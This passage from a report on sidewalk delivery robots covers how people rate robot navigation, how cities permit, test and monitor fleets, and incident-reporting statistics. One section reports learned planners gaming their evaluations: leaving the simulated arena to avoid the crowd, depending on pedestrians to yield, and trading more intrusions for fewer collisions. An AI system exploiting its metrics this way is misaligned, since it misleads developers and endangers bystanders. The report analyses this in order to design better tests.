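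SN26 is also better at predicting the group's average opinion than any one person's. On a 0-to-1 scale, its error was 0.053 for average ratings on the control questions and 0.160 for single ratings in the test set.

Surprisingly, removing the inputs for urgency and preferred speed barely raised the average error, from 0.160 to 0.162, while removing the intrusion inputs raised it to 0.191. The researchers attribute the small effect of urgency and speed partly to the language model, whose estimates for different aspects of a task sometimes conflicted. The remaining inputs, such as the importance of the task, may also carry much of the same information.

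In staged comparisons, the description of the robot's task did affect the scores. A robot looking for a fire extinguisher scored close to zero at 0.2 m/s, and SN26's scores allowed it closer passes than a robot carrying samples of a deadly virus. These results look sensible, but people did not rate those trips.

### Ratings from outside and inside the encounter

Raters who watch dots move on a screen can see distances and speeds clearly, but no robot is coming towards them. Two studies from overlapping research teams in Turin help show how much that difference matters, because both used the same model of robot and the same eight situations. The robot drove at up to 0.6 m/s in a 4 by 5 m laboratory area, and the situations included passing in a corridor, crossing paths, a narrow blind turn, and a curious person who kept getting in the way.

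The earlier study, *Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025), recorded three runs of each situation and turned them into overhead animations. Seventy people in Italy, Spain and France, aged 20 to 60, rated the 24 runs from 1 to 5 for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and foresight in avoiding people. The study then compared these ratings with 11 computed measures.

The measures that best matched the answers were the average minimum distance to the closest person, the shares of time spent at intimate and social distances, the time to reach the goal, and the robot's average speed. Speed was related to foresight but not to friendliness. None of the measures captured smoothness well, and only the time to reach the goal matched it at all. The robot's total turning didn't match it, though it seems an obvious candidate.

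The researchers also had software sort the runs into two groups, once by the survey answers and once by the computed measures. With all 11 measures, the two sortings agreed no better than chance, scoring −0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then tried all 2,047 combinations of measures, and the best scored 0.54. With so many combinations and only 24 runs, some would match well by luck, so the best combination needs a test on new recordings.

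In the later study, the people who rated the robot had met it in person. Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *RESONATE*, ran eight planners five times in each situation, 320 runs in all, with 30 volunteers walking around the robot. The volunteers did not know which planner was controlling it. In two of the situations, planners that kept a greater minimum distance also received higher safety ratings, as the animations would suggest. The pattern was different in the narrow turn.

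| Planner | Runs that reached the goal | Average minimum distance | Naturalness | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA, which picks the next speed and turn | 5 of 5 | 0.36 m | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| DWA with a social-force cost | 1 of 5 | 0.83 m | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| MPPI, which compares many paths further ahead | 3 of 5 | 0.50 m | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| MPPI with a social-force cost | 5 of 5 | 0.52 m | 3.9 | 3.8 |

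The planner that stayed furthest from people got the lowest rating, because it usually stopped in the turn just as a pedestrian appeared. Plain MPPI got the highest rating even though it failed to reach the goal in two of its five runs. Bystanders have no reason to care whether the delivery arrives, so success rate captures little of what they experience.

These ratings are rough because each planner had only five runs in each situation. After correction for the number of comparisons, the ratings differed significantly only for naturalness at the narrow turn, where DWA with the social-force cost did worse than both MPPI versions in the table. The volunteers were aged 20 to 40, three-quarters were men, and most had some familiarity with robots. Even so, the study adds to earlier evidence that the distance a robot keeps from people does not always match how comfortable they feel.

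### What a recorded path leaves out

A robot might pass two people at the same speed and distance, one who has watched it approach and one who is looking at a phone. Only the second person jumps, but if both follow the same path, data on position and speed won't show the difference. A robot that is overtaking someone may not have a camera pointed at the person's face either. Francis and colleagues note that positions alone leave out facial expressions, gestures and gaze. Warning people in time with a light or sound also doesn't improve a robot's score on the standard measures.

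Most measures also treat each trip separately. Someone who works on a street may find the first robot of the day amusing and the twelfth tiresome, even if all twelve behave identically. Familiarity can also make a robot look safer than it is. Francis and colleagues report that robots with a good record around their own developers later collided with visitors, probably because the developers had unconsciously learned to keep out of the way. A company that tests its robots mainly among staff could overestimate their safety for the same reason.

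People who avoid the robots drop out of the data. Suppose a robot is too close for 5% of each encounter with 90 people, and for 30% of each encounter with ten others who can't easily move aside. The average is 7.5%. If those ten start using another street, the average falls to 5%, and the company can report a one-third improvement without changing anything. Counting pedestrians before and after the robots arrive, including how many use wheelchairs or canes, could reveal some of this avoidance.

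Averages also hide the people a robot treats worst. Suppose two robots each pass 100 people with an average gap of 0.9 m. One always leaves 0.9 m. The other leaves 0.99 m for 90 people and 0.1 m for the remaining ten. Most people would much prefer to meet the first robot. Francis and colleagues recommend showing the whole distribution, for example as a histogram. A single extra figure would already help:

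W = average gap in the closest 10% of passes

Here W is 0.9 m for the first robot and 0.1 m for the second. Developers should also calculate W separately for groups such as wheelchair users.

### Planners that learn to pass the test

These gaps matter more when developers use a metric to train a planner as well as to judge it. If a behavior raises the score without helping anyone, nothing in the training discourages it.

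In a popular simulated test of crowd navigation, the robot had to cross a 12 m by 12 m area with 20 people in it, but nothing stopped it from leaving the area and going around them. Li and Garcke (2026), in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, found that CrowdNav++, a well-known trained planner, did this in 16% of its successful runs. When they added walls and retrained it, its success rate was 74.5%, compared with the 87.0% its developers had reported without walls.

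The test was flawed because it counted avoiding the crowd as skill at moving through it. Leaving the area doesn't prove that CrowdNav++ had learned to exploit this flaw, since a planner with fixed rules and no training left even more often, in 32% of its successful runs. Going around a crowd can also be considerate if there is room.

There is stronger evidence that planners learn to rely on people getting out of the way. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) compares planners trained among simulated people who avoid the robot with planners trained among people who ignore it.

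| People in training | Success when people avoid the robot | Success when people ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the robot | 99.1% | 50.5% |
| Ignore the robot | 99.9% | 96.9% |

In the usual tests, where people make room, the planners perform almost identically. When people stop making room, the planners trained among cooperative people collide in 49.5% of runs. Their success had depended on pedestrians making room for them, which is what Responsibility is meant to measure.

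Several research teams now design their training to prevent this. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) makes the robot invisible to the simulated pedestrians so that it can't learn to force them to yield. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) calls a similar arrangement "ghost mode" and also rewards the robot for yielding. But a planner trained only with people who never cooperate may freeze in a real crowd. *Structured Graph Network for Constrained Robot Crowd Navigation with Low Fidelity Simulation* (2024) uses a compromise in which 80% of the simulated people ignore the robot and 20% react to it.

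A planner can also improve on the main measures while getting worse on one given less weight. Zhao and colleagues had a language model write and refine reward functions for CrowdNav++. The best function raised the success rate from 89.4% to 93.2% and cut collisions from 7.9% to 4.5% of runs. But it also raised the share of time the robot spent where people were about to walk from 4.2% to 7.7%. Two other automatic reward-design methods raised that share to over 7% as well.

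Avoiding collisions matters much more than avoiding intrusions, so accepting more intrusions in exchange for fewer collisions may be reasonable. But the crowd was simulated, so no real bystanders were asked whether they would accept that trade. The method's early screening ranked rewards by success, progress and collisions. Later rounds also showed the language model the intrusion figures, yet intrusion still increased, so showing a measure during development doesn't guarantee that it will have much influence on the result.

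A learned metric would not solve the problem. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suggest that developers could use a good one to train planners, though they haven't tried this with SN26. Such a planner would tend to choose paths that the metric overrates. Suppose it compares 100 paths that people would all rate 0.5, and the metric's errors on them are independent, with a typical size of 0.1. The highest-scoring path would get about 0.75 on average, although it is no better than the rest. Training repeats this selection many times.

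Somebody also has to write the task description that SN26 uses, and a company could make a lunch delivery sound urgent so that its robot's close passes are judged more leniently. Anyone comparing robots with such a metric should therefore use the same description for all of them.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some measures out of training and saving them for the final test. Developers should also include pedestrians who don't react, measure whether the robot or the pedestrian did the avoiding, and look at the worst passes as well as the average. If a planner does well on all of these, they should then test it with people and ask what meeting the robot was like, which Francis and colleagues call the "gold standard".

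## How can a city or regulator check a fleet?

A city can't test a fleet as thoroughly as its developer can, because the city didn't write the software and doesn't hold the recordings. But it can set conditions before the robots arrive, watch them on the street, and withdraw their permit if they behave badly.

Miami-Dade County in Florida tried to write rules for all of this in 2026. The plan had failed by December because of its cost, but the draft is detailed enough to show what such rules catch and what they miss.

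### What goes into a permit

Miami-Dade County's *Ordinance relating to the operation of personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2026), introduced in July, would have required every company to get a permit lasting up to a year. The application had to list each robot's identification number, the fleet's size and service area, a 24-hour contact, proof of insurance, and the company's "safety and monitoring protocols". The draft didn't specify what those protocols should contain, so a company could have met this condition with a general statement of intent.

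The insurance requirement was also low. It was set at the state minimum of $100,000 for a company's whole fleet, while the cyclist suing Avride in Austin is asking for $250,000 for a single collision.

The speed limits changed as the proposal moved forward. It cleared the county's Transportation Committee in October, according to Miami Today's *Robot food cart rules require delivery slowdown* (2026). Hits 97.3's *Miami-Dade Delivery Robots Could Soon Face New Speed Limits and Fines!* (2026) lists the limits that commissioners were due to vote on in November.

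| Rule | July draft | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on sidewalks | 10 mph | 8 mph |
| Speed in busy pedestrian areas | 6 mph | 6 mph |
| Speed in crosswalks | 5 mph | 10 mph |
| Longest idle time on a sidewalk, unless delivering | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |

Even 8 mph (3.6 m/s) is faster than any impact in the Swiss crash tests, which found a 32% risk of serious chest injury for a child at 3.1 m/s. The July draft also required brakes that could bring a robot to "an immediate stop", which is physically impossible. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², a robot needs 6.3 m to stop from 10 mph and 4.3 m from 8 mph. A condition such as "stops within 2 m from its top speed" would be easy to test and would limit most robots to about 5 mph.

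Idle time is a poor measure of obstruction. The November limit of 30 minutes matches the one Miami Beach has adopted, according to Miami Today. *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021), from Los Angeles's transportation department (LADOT), classifies a robot as "dwelling" for up to an hour and as parked only after that. But a robot can strand a wheelchair user in the road in under a minute. A separate clause in Miami-Dade's draft handled this better by forbidding robots to impede access to curb ramps for any length of time.

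Under state law, Florida cities can't ban the robots or decide how many operate, according to a Miami Herald story about Coral Gables. But the county's draft let officials limit the number of robots under each permit, as long as the limit didn't amount to a ban. A company might have challenged that clause in court.

### What a certificate is worth

A city could save work by asking for a certificate from a testing laboratory, but the available standards, such as ISO 13482 for service robots, cover only part of what bystanders need. Two other standards often come up in discussions of public spaces.

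| Document | What it covers | Status | Binding on a sidewalk fleet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 4448, part 1 | An overview of mobile robots in public areas | Published in 2024 as a technical report | No, it contains no requirements |
| ISO 4448, later parts | Subjects such as conduct on sidewalks and exchange of data | In preparation when part 1 appeared | Only if a law or permit adopts them |
| UL 3300 | Electrical, fire and mechanical safety of service robots and similar machines | Published | Only if a law, permit or buyer requires it |
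| South Korea's certificate for outdoor robots | Driving tests, for robots up to 500 kg and 15 km/h | In force since November 2023 | Yes, for robots that use sidewalks |

ISO 4448 is the standard closest to the subject, but it is an overview, so a company can't comply with it. Meeting UL 3300 is evidence that a robot's battery is unlikely to catch fire, but not that the robot will back out of a narrow passage for a wheelchair.

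Seoul's robots come under the stricter Korean scheme. It has 16 test items, including whether a robot stays in its permitted area and how it uses a crosswalk, and it requires operators to carry insurance. Even so, robots observed during the fieldwork in Seoul rarely moved aside for anyone, so a robot can pass a safe-driving test and still leave all the yielding to pedestrians.

### Staging the difficult encounters

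A city can test a robot by staging the encounters that have caused trouble and watching what it does. The thresholds below are suggestions, mostly taken from the rules earlier in this report.

| Scenario | What the testers do | The robot passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow passage | Narrow a sidewalk to 1.6 m for 10 m and send a pedestrian in from the far end | It waits outside, or keeps to the edge at 0.5 m/s or less |
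| Blind corner | Push a child-sized dummy out 1 m ahead of it | It stops before touching the dummy |
| Curb ramp | Have a wheelchair user cross towards the ramp where it is waiting | The ramp is clear before the wheelchair gets there |
| Emergency scene | Have several people kneel around someone lying on the sidewalk | It keeps at least 3 m away, and turns back or calls a remote operator within 30 seconds |
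| Contact | Press a padded dummy against it | It stays still until an operator has looked at the scene |
| Lost connection | Cut its link to the operator halfway over a crosswalk | It finishes crossing and stops where it blocks nobody |

The last scenario tests how a robot handles a conflict in Miami-Dade's draft, which required a robot to stop automatically when it lost its signal but forbade it to stop in a crosswalk. A robot that loses its signal in a crosswalk can obey both rules only if it can get off the road without help.

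A single successful run is weak evidence that a robot is reliable. A robot that fails a scenario with probability p will pass n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest failure rate that remains reasonably possible after n clean runs. Thirty clean runs therefore rule out only failure rates above about 10%, while 300 rule out rates above 1%. At two minutes each, 300 runs take ten hours, which is a modest requirement for access to a city's sidewalks.

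The testers should vary the width, lighting and timing between runs without announcing them beforehand. Otherwise a company could tune its planner to the test, as some planners in simulation learned to rely on cooperative pedestrians. A company should also repeat the tests after any major software change, because a certificate for the old planner is weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

### Watching the robots at work

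Once a fleet is running, software can check it continuously. Each robot sends its position, speed and status to a program that compares them with the rules for that place. The program might flag a robot that exceeds the zone's speed limit for more than 2 seconds or stands on a curb ramp for more than 5 seconds.

A city or regulator can check a fleet from its data only if the data are detailed enough. If robots report their positions every 30 seconds, a 5-second blockage has a one in six chance of coinciding with a report. Satellite positioning can also be off by several meters between tall buildings, enough to make a robot appear on the wrong side of a ramp. The Mobility Data Specification, a data format that cities first used for shared scooters, has included delivery robots since 2023. It mainly covers where vehicles are and what state they are in, so a city would have to ask separately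 for the robots' distance from pedestrians.

A monitoring system can also send limits to the robots. Miami-Dade's draft required geofencing, which limits where a robot may go and how fast it may travel in each place. According to GRASP Lab, Serve similarly made its robots slow down around bus shelters after its crash in Chicago.

These checks all rely on the robot's own sensors. A robot that fails to detect a toddler will record no close pass, so the robots with the worst perception may report the fewest close passes. A city should therefore put observers or temporary cameras at a few busy corners and compare their counts of close passes with the company's.

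Regulators should also check remote operators. Miami-Dade's draft required companies to "maintain the capability to monitor delivery devices in real time", but that doesn't require anyone to be watching. Suppose one operator looks after 20 robots and each needs two minutes of help an hour. The operator is then busy for 40 minutes of every hour, so a robot that gets stuck on a ramp has a two in three chance of waiting for help. A permit should set a maximum response time and let the company decide how to staff for it.

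Operators' training matters as much as their attention. Software tests alone would not have caught the problem behind Coco's own bus shelter crash. Coco said the robot's sensors had not malfunctioned, and it retrained its operators never to steer robots through shelters, however clear the view looked.

The public can report what sensors miss, if complaints reach the city. Chicago created its 311 category for the robots in December 2025, a year after Coco's launch there. Miami-Dade's draft required a code on each robot that a bystander could scan to get the company's contact details. Complaints would have gone to the company, and the county might never have heard of them. A blind pedestrian would also have struggled to find the code. A better system would send every complaint to the city's own line, with a copy to the company, and accept a time and place from callers who don't know the robot's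 number.

### What companies have to report

Chicago and Miami-Dade have each adopted part of a good reporting system. CBS News found that Chicago's permit terms require companies to report injuries. With the monthly reports that WBEZ described, the city can compare injuries with miles traveled. Smart Cities Dive reported in 2022 that the city would probably assess the program halfway through and check complaints.

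Miami-Dade's July draft was stricter about individual incidents. Companies had to report any injury or property damage "caused by or stemming from" a robot within 24 hours. That wording is broad enough to cover passengers who fall when a bus brakes for a robot. But the draft didn't require monthly reports or mileage, so the county couldn't have calculated an incident rate. The 24 hours also started at the time of the incident, although a company may not learn of an injury until the person sees a doctor.

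Seoul relies more on the certificate before deployment and on insurance afterwards. Insurers learn about injuries from claims, but they don't learn when a robot makes someone step off a curb, because nobody files a claim for that.

US federal reporting does little to fill these gaps. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Standing General Order has required companies with automated vehicles to report certain crashes on public roads. They must report the most serious ones, such as a fatal crash or a collision with a pedestrian, within five days. But the order covers only motor vehicles, which federal law defines as vehicles made primarily for use on public streets, roads and highways, so it almost certainly doesn't apply to sidewalk robots.

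Coco 2 is harder to classify because it can use streets and bike lanes. But the agency has long excluded unusually shaped vehicles that can't exceed 20 mph, and Coco 2's top speed is 13 mph. If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, the crash therefore probably doesn't have to appear in a federal database, as it would if a driverless taxi had done it.

### What a million miles can prove

After the crash in March 2026, Coco's Carl Hansen said that in over a million miles of deliveries, this was the first time one of its robots had "collided with a structure like this" (quoted by Government Technology). His statement covers only collisions with bus shelters and similar structures, so a city can't conclude from it that the robots had injured nobody.

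Suppose a fleet really had covered a million miles without a serious injury. If serious injuries happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is:

P(none) = e^(−λm)

Setting this to 5% gives λ = 3.0/m, the same rule of three as for the staged tests. A million miles without a serious injury therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about three per million miles.

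| Distance without a serious injury | Highest rate still reasonably possible |
|---|---|
| 30,000 miles (about the Chicago total for 2025) | 100 per million miles |
| 1 million miles | 3 per million miles |
| 10 million miles | 0.3 per million miles |
| 30 million miles | 0.1 per million miles |

If 1,000 robots each travel 10 miles a day, they cover a million miles every 100 days. At three serious injuries per million miles, that fleet would seriously injure someone about every 33 days. The true rate may be far lower, but a million miles isn't enough to tell.

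Chicago's own figures are even less conclusive. At least one person needed stitches after tripping over a robot there in autumn 2025, a year in which the two fleets covered nearly 30,000 miles. That is about 33 such injuries per million miles, with a 95% range from roughly 1 to 190. A city can't tell from one year of injuries at this scale whether a fleet is safe or dangerous.

The miles also have to come from the robots a city is being asked to approve. Human pilots guided Coco's earlier robots, so much of its million miles may reflect the pilots' skill more than the software in Coco 2.

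### Miles or encounters?

Miles are a crude measure of exposure because a robot can't run into anyone on an empty street. If two fleets each travel 100,000 miles, one in a quiet suburb and the other downtown, the downtown fleet will usually encounter more people.

| | Suburb | Downtown |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per mile | 2 | 60 |
| Total encounters | 200,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Injuries | 1 | 3 |
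| Injuries per million miles | 10 | 30 |
| Injuries per million encounters | 5 | 0.5 |

The downtown fleet looks three times as dangerous per mile but ten times as safe per encounter, though with so few injuries, either difference could be chance. If a city counted injuries only per mile, a company could improve its record by adding trips along empty streets.

No single measure of exposure fits every kind of incident. To count encounters, a city has to define them, for example as a person coming within 3 m of a robot, and the robot has to detect the person. This count leaves out passengers on a bus that brakes for a robot, because they never come within 3 m of it. Mileage doesn't include the time a robot spends standing still, when people can still trip over it. A city should collect miles, encounters, road crossings and hours on the sidewalk, and divide the number of each kind of incident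 by the measure that fits it.

Near misses can provide evidence much sooner than injuries. The cameras in Arizona recorded 40 dangerous conflicts in roughly 3,000 robot passes. If there were only 20 in the next 3,000 passes after a software update, a difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in 100. At a starting rate of three serious injuries per million miles, the fleet would have to travel more than 13 million miles before the update and as many after it to show the same drop in serious injuries. Near misses don't predict injuries perfectly, but using them is much better than waiting for enough injuries to be certain.

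### Who decides what counts

Company reports include only the incidents a company decides to file. By 8 December 2025, residents had submitted over 350 incident reports through the petition's website, according to Axios. The robots travelled nearly 30,000 miles that year, so residents filed about one report for every 86 miles. The companies filed a "handful" of reports, and if that means five, they filed one for every 6,000 miles.

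Much of this gap probably comes from definitions. The permit terms require reports of injuries, while the most common theme in the petition's unverified entries is obstruction, so a robot that blocks a crosswalk may not appear in the city's files. Those files do include a Coco robot recovered from a canal and three Serve robots that somebody flipped over, so the companies seem more willing to record harm to their robots than inconvenience to pedestrians.

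Even injuries can be hard to count. Anthony Jonas told CBS News that he stumbled over a robot in Chicago and hit an eyelid on its visibility flag, and that he needed urgent care and stitches. He may be the man who tripped while trying to catch a bus, or this may be a second case. A regulator could tell which if reports included an incident number.

Outside databases can't make up for missing reports because they depend on the news. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of the two bus shelter crashes, videos of which had already gone viral. Journalists can request official files, as Koebler did in *Coco delivery robot reports (Mayor's Office)* (2023) and *Starship delivery robot reports (University of Illinois at Chicago)* (2023), but these requests can only turn up reports that somebody filed.

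A city can estimate how many contacts between robots and people go unreported by comparing the company's reports with bystanders' reports. Suppose the company reports 40 contacts in a year, bystanders report 30, and 12 appear in both sets. The company recorded 12 of the bystanders' 30, or 40%. If it recorded 40% of all contacts, there were about 40/0.4 = 100. The true number is probably higher, because dramatic incidents are more likely to appear in both sets.

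A city can also pick encounters at random and compare the video with the company's log. If 5% of encounters contain an unreported obstruction, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The company could blur faces first, and the city wouldn't need to keep the footage.

### Confidentiality and cost

Companies may object that detailed reports would help their competitors. Waymo sued California's motor vehicle department in 2022 to keep parts of its permit application secret, including how its cars handle certain emergencies, and a judge sided with it at an early stage. Under the federal crash-reporting order, companies can also ask the regulator to withhold their description of what happened. They do have a real interest in protecting a planner's code and weights, which cost money to develop. But the time, place and outcome of a collision on a public sidewalk are not trade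 secrets, since the person the robot hit already knows them.

Cost is a better objection, and it stopped Miami-Dade's plan to regulate food delivery robots. Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026) reported on 2 December that the plan would cost the county more than its fees would bring in, which county code doesn't allow. The July draft had left the fee to a later administrative order, so a new version could set a higher fee or reduce the county's duties.

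Miami Beach charges $100 a year for each robot. At that rate, a county with 200 robots would collect $20,000, far too little to pay an inspector. If an inspector costs $100,000 a year, the county would have to charge $500 per robot, which is about 17 cents per delivery for a robot that makes ten deliveries a day on 300 days a year. A company that can't afford that has a weak business, and without the higher fee, taxpayers would have to fund the oversight or go without it.

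### Taking the permit away

Small fines usually have little effect on operators. Miami-Dade's draft set fines of $250 for a first violation and $500 for later ones. If officials noticed one blocked ramp in 100, the average fine per blocked ramp would be at most $5, which may be less than the cost of rerouting the robot.

The draft had no explicit procedure for suspending a permit, so the county's strongest tool would have been to refuse to renew it after a year. Miami Beach can suspend or remove permits and impound robots, but only after a six-month grace period.

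A city should decide in advance what triggers each step. One serious injury should be enough to keep the fleet out of similar situations until the company has explained the cause, since waiting for a reliable rate would mean waiting for more injuries. For common problems, a statistical trigger works better. If a fleet normally causes ten blocked ramps a month, random variation will produce 18 or more only about once in 70 months, so a count of 18 justifies an inspection. The penalty for hiding an incident should be larger than the penalty for causing one, because otherwise strict rules give companies a reason to report less.

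### A minimum record

The record for each incident should reach the city within 24 hours of the company learning about it, with corrections later. It needs these entries:

| Entry for each incident | Gap it closes |
|---|---|
| Incident number, robot number, time and exact place | Two accounts of one injury look like two injuries, or the reverse |
| Type, from a fixed list: contact, fall, near miss, blocked path, property damage, obstruction of emergency workers | The company decides what counts |
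| Everyone affected, including people the robot didn't touch, and any visible mobility aid | Bus passengers and wheelchair users disappear from the totals |
| Speed and distance to the nearest person, for 30 seconds before and after | Nobody can check whether the robot slowed down or moved again too soon |
| Software version, who was in control, and how long an operator took to respond | Software gets the blame or credit for a person's decision |
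| The injured person's account and the company's, side by side | "Walked away" replaces "needed stitches" |
| Confirmation that the company has kept the video | Evidence is gone before anyone asks for it |
| Cause and remedy, or "unknown" | The same fault recurs at another junction |

A near miss could be defined as a robot and a person passing through the same spot within 1.5 seconds of each other, the threshold from the Arizona study. A path could count as blocked whenever someone has to stop, turn back or step off the sidewalk.

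The monthly record supplies what the incident files can't:

- miles, encounters, road crossings, and hours moving and standing, for each neighborhood
- the number of incidents of each type, including zeros
- the average gap in the closest 10% of passes
- breaches that the monitoring software flagged, and how much of the data was missing
- the number of robots per operator, and the slowest 10% of response times
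- complaints, and how long the company took to answer them
- software changes, with their dates
- the results of the city's check of 60 random encounters

The city should publish both records without names or video. If a fleet of 100 robots, about the number in Chicago, had 100 incident reports a month and each took half an hour of staff time, the total would be 50 hours a month. At $40 an hour, that would cost $2,000 a month, or $20 per robot.
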